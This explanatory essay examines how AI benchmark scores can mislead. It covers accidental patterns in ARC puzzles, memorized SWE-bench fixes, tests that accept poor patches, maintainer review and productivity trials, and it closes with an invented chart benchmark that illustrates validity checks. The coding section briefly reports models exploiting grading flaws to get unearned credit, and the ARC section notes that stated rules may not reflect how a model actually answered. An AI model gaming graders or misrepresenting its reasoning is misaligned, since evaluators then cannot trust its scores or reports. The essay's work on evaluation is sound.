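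The few examples in an ARC puzzle usually fit more than one rule, so a solver may produce the right grid using a rule the designer never thought of. The non-target cue is then an accidental pattern in the examples. ARC has no answer options to compare, and a lucky guess at a whole grid is unlikely.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, introduced a simpler set of puzzles, grouped by 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests. People solved 91% of the tests, the best program from an ARC competition solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

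### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Two years later, models had caught up with people on this test. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models were using the intended concepts. They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the output grid and the rule behind it. They labelled each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or wrong, and did the same with rules that people had written for the 2023 study.

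Models usually receive the grids as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. The numbers are arbitrary, but a model can still sort and compare them. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer on the test.

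Two invented rows show the difference. In the row 3, 5, 8, each number occurs once, and 5 is both the second smallest and the middle number. In the row 5, 3, 8, the middle number is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

The table's three columns on rules cover only answers with a correct grid. The last column counts every test on which the model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The last column's figure for text is calculated from the published percentages.

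| Solver and input | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Intended rule, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
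| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | not known |

The human accuracy of 73% counts only first attempts, while the older figure of 91% presumably allowed more than one. The human shares leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to label, and nobody collected rules from people whose grids were wrong.

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but the rule it gave was unintended or wrong for about 27% of those grids, compared with 9% for people. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although Claude's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. Ranking the two models by accuracy would therefore be misleading about which one understood more of the puzzles.

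The comparison with people is not quite fair, because they saw only coloured grids, not the numbers. People working from rows of digits might also have noticed patterns in them. But o3's share of unintended and wrong rules was about as high with images, at 30%. It could run Python code in these tests, so it may have turned some of the images back into numbers.

### Right rules behind wrong grids

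When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the right rule. Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5% of the tests but produced a correct grid on only 5.8%. The models often got the grid's size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

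A score can also be too low, as Tawney complained about the compass. The image scores understate how well the models found abstract rules, but they are a reasonable guide for anyone who needs a model to copy a grid from a picture. The models also found the intended rule less often with images than with text, so trouble producing the output grid explains only part of the drop in scores.

Strict rules about answer format can also make a model seem less able than it is. Claude sometimes added brackets or commas that the instructions didn't ask for, and those grids were counted as wrong under the official scoring. When Beger and colleagues accepted other formats, Claude's accuracy on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. The change was small for most of the other models and settings.

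### Whether the stated rule was the one used

A model may not have solved the puzzle with the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched its accompanying grid, and it did in 92% to 98% of the answers they could judge. If a model states an odd rule and its grid contains exactly the mistake that rule would cause, the model very probably used that rule. A match is weaker evidence when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and the shortcut may both produce the same grid. The model could find the answer from a pattern in the numbers and then explain it as a person would.

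When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule got the same label in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. The shares in the table are therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

In a small follow-up that didn't use stated rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which have no obvious order. On ARC's public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the digits had been helping the model somewhat. It may have used their order, or it may have had more practice with grids written in digits, since ARC puzzles in that format have been public for years.

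### What new grids add

Another way to test a rule is to try it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that turns each puzzle into a small program that can produce any number of grids. They made 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. With one test grid per puzzle, many of the puzzles it solved on only some grids would have counted as solved.

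The model may still have had the right rule for some of the other 77%. A model that knows the rule but slips on one grid in twenty will get all ten right only 60% of the time. To tell slips from shortcuts, someone would have to check whether the wrong grids all follow the same unintended rule. Mondorf and colleagues also tested only models with downloadable weights, which were well behind the leading ones.

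More examples help too, because each one can rule out some accidental patterns. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples, for 58%. Some of this gain may come from having more training data.

New grids expose a shortcut only if they break the pattern it relies on. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. Partly hidden shapes tend to have gaps, so this rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all of the puzzle's test grids. Catching it would require a stack in which the bottom shape is not the sparsest. The mirrored items in the argument test worked in a similar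 way, reversing the right answer while keeping the options the same.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could write each puzzle's rule as a program, which a computer can run on hundreds of new grids. The models also had to judge whether pairs of grids followed the rule, make a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. On 400 of the original ARC puzzles, five models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five of these tasks only 21% to 58% of the time.

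Some of that drop occurs because a model has five chances to fail. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while five repeats of the same task exposed one in 20.2%, so varying the tasks made only a small difference.

The paper also emphasizes that models often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly. This is less striking than it sounds, because a wrong answer nearly always conflicts with a correct program, and each task ran in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at what it had written.

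### Does the route matter?

Objecting to an unintended rule may seem pedantic if the rule gives the right answer. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition doesn't require a humanlike method. Moberg defended the two-point test in a similar way, arguing that the threshold predicts whether a patient can grip precisely.

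Beger and colleagues accept part of this in their 2025 paper. They say that non-humanlike reasoning can be desirable in AI, for example to find new patterns in protein sequences. But they hold that models will need human abstractions to generalize and to explain their reasoning in terms people understand.

Their data allow a rough test of the claim about generalizing, although they don't report this calculation. With text input, the three models stated an intended rule 772 times and got the next grid right in 686 of those cases, or 89%. They stated an unintended rule that also fitted the examples 312 times, and got the next grid right in only 158, or 51%. Hard puzzles probably explain some of the gap, since they are likely to produce both more unintended rules and more mistakes.

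An unintended rule can still work on new puzzles. For a puzzle about "inside" and "outside", Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but it is quite a good working definition of "outside" and would work on many new grids.

The disagreement is partly about what people do with the answer. If they can check it, they have little reason to care how the model found it. A computer has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, so the proof is correct however Claude arrived at each step. But people mostly use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on cases that nobody will check. How the model found its answers then matters whenever the new cases might lack the pattern it relied on.

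### ARC scores in late 2026

The models in the 2025 study are now far behind the best ones. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4 all score 98.5% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%. The winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

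Scores this high limit how often a model can be using fragile shortcuts. If unintended rules still failed on half of new grids, a model that scored 98.5% could be using them on at most about 3% of the puzzles, or about 6% if it had two independent attempts at each. But a stronger model may also find unintended rules that fail less often, and the score can't show whether it has.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which a model must discover the goal by trial and error. Here the main problem has been scores that were too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games after solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next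 and compress long histories.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. The saved reasoning contains only what the model had already seen or worked out, so the lower score seems to reflect forgetting more than an inability to solve the games.

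The set-up even changes which model comes first. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard set-up with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. When the models can keep their reasoning, Astra scores 100% and Fable 97.7%. The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, while the other better reflects what a model can do when its developer chooses the software around it. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

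## Coding benchmarks compared with what maintainers accept

Software looks easier to test than abstract reasoning, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, checks models' code this way. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on the website GitHub. Each task begins with an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has already resolved. The model receives the issue and the project's *repository* (its code files) as it was before the fix, and writes a *patch* (a set of changes to the code).

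A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which helps show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. The benchmark is meant to measure the ability to fix problems in real software, but the score measures whether a patch passes tests that a developer wrote to check one particular fix.

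### Naming the file without the repository

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) did a zero-signal run for one part of the task, finding the file that needs to change. They gave ten models the issue and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked for that file's exact path. OpenAI's o3 named the right file on 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The repositories have about 760 Python files on average, so a random pick would almost never be right.

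This doesn't show that o3 remembered the answers, because some issues mention the file, and a developer who knows a popular project well could often name the right file. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on other issues, and separately scored the issues that had no file path or import statement (a line of code that can reveal the path). The table shows averages of their charted results for the ten models.

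| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues with no path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Popular Python projects outside SWE-bench | 50% | 37% |

The outside projects include NumPy and pandas, which are so widely used that the models very probably trained on their code. If the models were relying only on general knowledge of popular projects, they should have done about as well on the outside projects as on those in SWE-bench. They did 17 points worse, which suggests that they remembered some of the SWE-bench issues and their fixes.

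Liang and colleagues also argue that models are especially familiar with the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The averages don't support this, because the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects. They seem to have an advantage only on the older issues.

The gap could also have causes other than memory. Newer issues may involve files that developers added or moved after a model's training ended, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many files the outside projects have. But they found a similar pattern when they deleted whole functions from a file and asked models to rewrite them. With Claude 4 Opus, 35% of the five-token sequences matched the official fix on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on newer issues and 14% on outside projects.

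This evidence doesn't show how many points memory adds to a normal score. In the real test, a model can search the repository for the file, and it still has to write a working fix. The issue can also contain the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, which found the complete solution in the issue in about a third of the cases.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

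In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and to models' exposure to the answers in training.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the issue never mentioned. The remaining seven had other problems.

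One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem still fails if its function has a different name.

Flaws of this kind make scores too low, but they also give an advantage to models trained on the original fix, which can reproduce the function names the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, equal to 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. One of them required a parameter, edit_only, that the issue didn't explicitly mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, and a model could guess some of the names.

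OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced specific details of some fixes, though the evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. GPT-5.2 had a hint that gave away most of the fix, which was to skip a database query when the username is missing. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced the problem description and the exact code change.

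OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its examples show that models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't say how many tasks they had seen or how much lower the scores would be without this exposure.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced as harder and more resistant to memorization. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

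These counts imply that the leading model passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. On tasks with overly strict tests, a model could pass by remembering or guessing the required details.

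The testing company Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro in its rankings with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's problems come from private code, which models are less likely to have seen.

### What maintainers would merge

A more direct way to check a coding score is to show the patches to a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with SWE-bench Verified. Its study is a criterion test, as gratings are for two-point discrimination. The title gives the main result, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project, and maintainers "merge" it into the main version when they accept it.

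METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

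The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers differ in what they insist on, and a project's standards can change. Because a perfect record was not a realistic target for the models, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

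Together, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. Based on METR's unadjusted figures, the maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%. The adjustment raises this to about 31%, and METR puts the average gap between the adjusted score and the test score at 24 points. The maintainers accepted roughly 38% of the model patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written patches.

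The adjustment depends on 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true human rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

The meaning of the gap depends on why the maintainers refused the patches. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These may well have fixed the bug, and someone who only wants to know whether models can fix bugs could reasonably give the model credit. The test score was wrong for other patches, which passed every test but broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

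Models with similar test scores can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker than the Claude models' code.

Among 27 issues, METR found only one case in which the maintainers wanted a patch that had failed the tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work, but METR's sample was small and the two studies used different standards. OpenAI asked whether a working fix could fail the tests, while a maintainer may turn down a working fix for its style.

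METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some of the old human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to be accepted. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

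The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

The problem may be worse on larger tasks. The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average, while those in METR's *Research Update* (2025) averaged more than 500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of METR's 18 tasks, but METR's staff judged that none of the patches they reviewed was ready to merge.

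Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and specified which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, even if the program works. Each task's author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution, which helps find gaps in the grading.

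One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same message, but the patch fails because a later change to the function could send part of the warning somewhere else. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent. An AI model grades patches on some of the criteria, and its judgments could be biased in ways the maintainers' are not.

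### Whether developers work faster

A more distant criterion is whether AI helps developers finish their work sooner. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The researchers calculated

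S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At 19%, a task that took two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it.

Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, according to METR. The trial doesn't prove that those scores were wrong. A developer who uses AI also spends time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output, and an expert on a project of a million lines may gain little from a tool that lacks their knowledge of the code. The trial does show that users' impressions are a poor substitute for a criterion test, since the developers were wrong even about the direction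 of the effect.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimate of S was −18% for ten developers from the original trial and −4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

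In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants were given the same task and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Using the same task means participants' choice of tasks can't affect the result, but the study compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

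Faster coding may also shift work to reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that AI coding tools raised productivity, but that not all of the gain reached the companies' software output. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. This is what we would expect if, as METR's merge study suggests, many patches that pass the tests still need work before a maintainer will accept them.

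### Three faults that people often confuse

Critics of coding benchmarks often combine three complaints: models have memorized the answers, the tests accept poor work, and the tasks are unlike real work. Only the first two let a model score well without the skill being tested.

A model that remembers a fix can pass without working out what was wrong. New or private issues help prevent this, but if the tests are weak, a model can still pass with a patch that doesn't fully work. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's checks were incorrect. Models can also sometimes exploit flaws in the grading software to get credit for work they haven't done.

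A model may have the skill that unrealistic tasks measure, but that skill may not be enough for the job. *RepoMirage* (2026) notes that more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changes to only one file. GPT-5 looked at just one file on 53.8% of the tasks it solved. A model that fixes a bug this way has really fixed it, unless it remembered the answer or the tests missed a fault. But its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a change that affects 30 files.

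This third fault could remain even if benchmark designers fixed the other two. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general ability. Those two could have earned every benchmark point honestly and still fallen short, because an employee's work may require things the benchmarks leave out.

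## What the cases share, where they differ, and which checks they call for

The touch test and the AI evaluations have the same basic weakness. They record an outcome, such as a right answer or a vote, but not how the person or model reached it. The results can mislead even when nobody cheats, because people and trained networks both tend to use whatever information helps.

| Test | Target ability | Non-target cue | How researchers exposed it | Remedy | What remained wrong |
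|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point touch test | Spatial acuity | Strength of the nerve response; timing with hand-held tools | Closed the gap; people still scored about 80% | Always use two points and ask their direction | Clinics kept the old test |
| Fake-speech detection | Recognizing synthetic speech | Length of silence | Trained a network on the length alone | Trim the silence; use new recordings | Trimming misses some silence and removes real evidence |
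| Chat leaderboards | Quality of answers | Length and formatting | Told one model to be wordy or brief | Adjust statistically; match lengths | Adjustment can penalize complete answers |
| Image questions | Understanding images | Wording and general knowledge | Withheld the images | Pair the images; filter the questions | Newer models get past old filters |
| Text questions | Inference or knowledge | Wording of the options or hypothesis | Hid the question or premise | Mirror the items; ask for free-form answers | Many questions don't work without options |
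| Abstract puzzles | Finding the intended rule | Accidental patterns in the examples | Compared stated rules with intended ones | Add grids that break the pattern | A model may not use the rule it states |
| Coding tasks | Fixing real software | Memory of published fixes; gaps in the tests | Withheld the code; asked maintainers to review patches | Use private tasks and maintainers' standards | Expert review is slow, and AI graders may be biased |

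The choice of remedy depends on where the cue comes from. A better caliper wouldn't change how skin and nerve endings respond to two close points, but audio files are easy to cut differently. Voters' preference for long answers will affect every new set of votes. If a model remembers a published fix, the surest remedy is a new task.

Some of these cues, such as the length of a chat answer, are partly legitimate, so removing them completely would also remove some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

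### Six checks on an invented benchmark

How much checking a benchmark needs depends on what someone wants to claim. In the framework of *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), an evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, such as accuracy on a particular exam, or a construct, such as reasoning ability. The evaluator then states the claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. A claim that a model "understands charts" needs much more evidence than a claim that it answers a certain set of chart questions.

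The benchmark, the two models and all the results in this example are invented. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about charts in company reports, each with four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The question writers copied the right answers from the charts and often made up rounder numbers for the wrong ones. As a result, the right option has the most digits in 400 of the questions.

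| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 78% | 74% |
| Charts removed | 34% | 27% |
| Equal number of digits in all options | 75% | 73% |
| 200 questions where the option with the most digits is right | 90% | 77% |
| The same 200 questions with redrawn charts, where that option is wrong | 70% | 72% |
| Score after statistical adjustment | 75% | 73% |
| Real reports, checked by accountants | 52% | 61% |

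The **zero-signal run**, which withholds the charts, comes first because it takes little work and doesn't require us to guess what the cue is. If a model were only guessing, it would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of runs. Model B's score is within that range, but model A's is well above it. The text must therefore contain cues to some answers, although model A may not rely on them when it can see the chart. A score at chance would show only that the model found no cue in the text alone, and the benchmark could still contain one.

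**Cue-only baseline.** Always choosing the option with the most digits scores 40%, more than enough to account for model A's score without charts, but this doesn't prove that model A used the rule. If the rule had scored 25%, the designers could have ruled out the number of digits as a useful cue by itself, but no other cue. A broader check is to train a text-only model on part of the benchmark and test it on the rest, as Brown and colleagues did. Such a model can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

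**Cue-matched control.** The designers now rewrite the options so that all four have the same number of digits. Model A's lead shrinks from four points, which was unlikely to be chance, to two, which could easily be chance. But the new wrong answers may also be harder to rule out. To check, the designers could rewrite another copy of the test just as heavily but leave the digit counts uneven. A model whose score doesn't change when the digit counts are matched probably gained little from that cue, though it may be using a different one.

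**A test where the cue and the target conflict.** The designers take 200 questions where the option with the most digits is right and redraw the charts to make another option right. Model A's score falls from 90% to 70%. It chooses the option with the most digits in 47 of its 60 mistakes, while an even spread across the wrong options would give 20. This is strong evidence that it uses the cue. If its mistakes were evenly spread, the redrawn charts might just be harder to read. Model B chooses that option in 25 of its 56 mistakes, compared with an expected 19, so it uses the cue little, if at all. A model that does equally well on both versions follows the chart when the chart and the cue conflict, but it could still use the cue when a chart is illegible.

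**Statistical adjustment.** This is most useful when designers can't change the test, as with votes that people have already cast. On the full benchmark, model A is right on 90% of the questions where the cue works and 70% of the rest. If the cue worked on only 25% of questions, as it would by chance, model A's expected score would be

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70% = 75%

This matches the result with equal digits, but real adjustments can be further off, as Hu and colleagues found with answer length. If an adjustment barely changes a score, the cues in the formula probably had little effect, provided the formula describes them correctly. A large change could mean either that the model used the cue or that the cue tends to accompany good answers.

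Other statistical methods deal with random error. NIST, the US standards institute, applied generalized linear mixed models, one family of these methods, to 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases this approach measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques, but a precise score can still depend on the wrong cue.

**Criterion test.** Finally, accountants check the models' work on 300 real reports. Model B does better by nine points, which is unlikely to be chance, so the benchmark ranked the wrong model first for this job. The result doesn't show why. The digits added only about three points to model A's score, so the real reports must also differ from the benchmark in some other way, perhaps because their charts are poorly scanned. If the accountants had also found model A better, the benchmark would have been a useful guide to this kind of work,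 even if the models had used unexpected methods.

The checks are in this order mainly because the later ones generally require more resources. Someone who already has a good criterion test could start with it and use the other checks to explain any disagreement. A criterion test can also reveal scores that are too low, which the first five checks mostly can't.

### How often researchers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They began with 46,114 articles, narrowed them down with a keyword search and an AI model, and had 29 experts make the final selection and answer a set of questions about each benchmark.

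Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Some compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). These comparisons are the review's nearest equivalents to a criterion test. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures don't cover zero-signal runs or cue-matched controls.

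The percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed 46 of the articles independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define the ability.
- Measure only that ability.
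- Choose representative items.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test in training.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the models' errors.
- Justify the benchmark's validity.

The second recommendation seems to cover non-target cues, but its advice is mostly about scores that are too low, for example because a model knows the answer but gets the required format wrong. Error analysis can help find cues that raise scores, but only on questions where the cue points to a wrong answer. If the right option always had the most digits, model A could score very well without making any mistakes that revealed the cue.

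### When benchmarks agree with one another

Researchers can also examine how scores on many benchmarks vary together. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), explains two standards from psychology. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and *discriminant validity* means that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores give little reason to think it measures mathematical ability in particular.

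A *latent factor model* expresses both standards in one equation:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one AI model's scores on all the tests, and f is its level on a few abilities, called factors, that nobody can observe directly. L measures how strongly each test is connected to each factor, and e is the error specific to each test. A computer estimates f, L and e from the scores of many AI models. Two mathematics tests should both have high values in L for the same factor, and a history quiz should have a lower value for that factor.

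Kearns applied this method to 4,395 AI models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks such as logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the factors accounted for, and larger models scored higher on it. Because larger models tend to do better at most things, this factor may reflect size more than any particular ability.

Kearns then added model size to the equation and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that including size showed the single dominant factor to be an illusion. But the S-shaped relationship alone produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of shape probably mattered more than including size. The new method predicted scores on held-out groups of questions somewhat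 better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

Even a well-fitting factor model can't separate an ability from a cue that all the tests share. Every question in Kearns's data was multiple choice. If some AI models are better at spotting the right option from its wording, they will score higher on many of the tests, and this skill will look like a general ability.

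### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance increasingly recommends that evaluators consider construct validity, but seldom specifies which checks to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance released in January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's AI centre, still lists how designers can achieve construct validity as an open problem.

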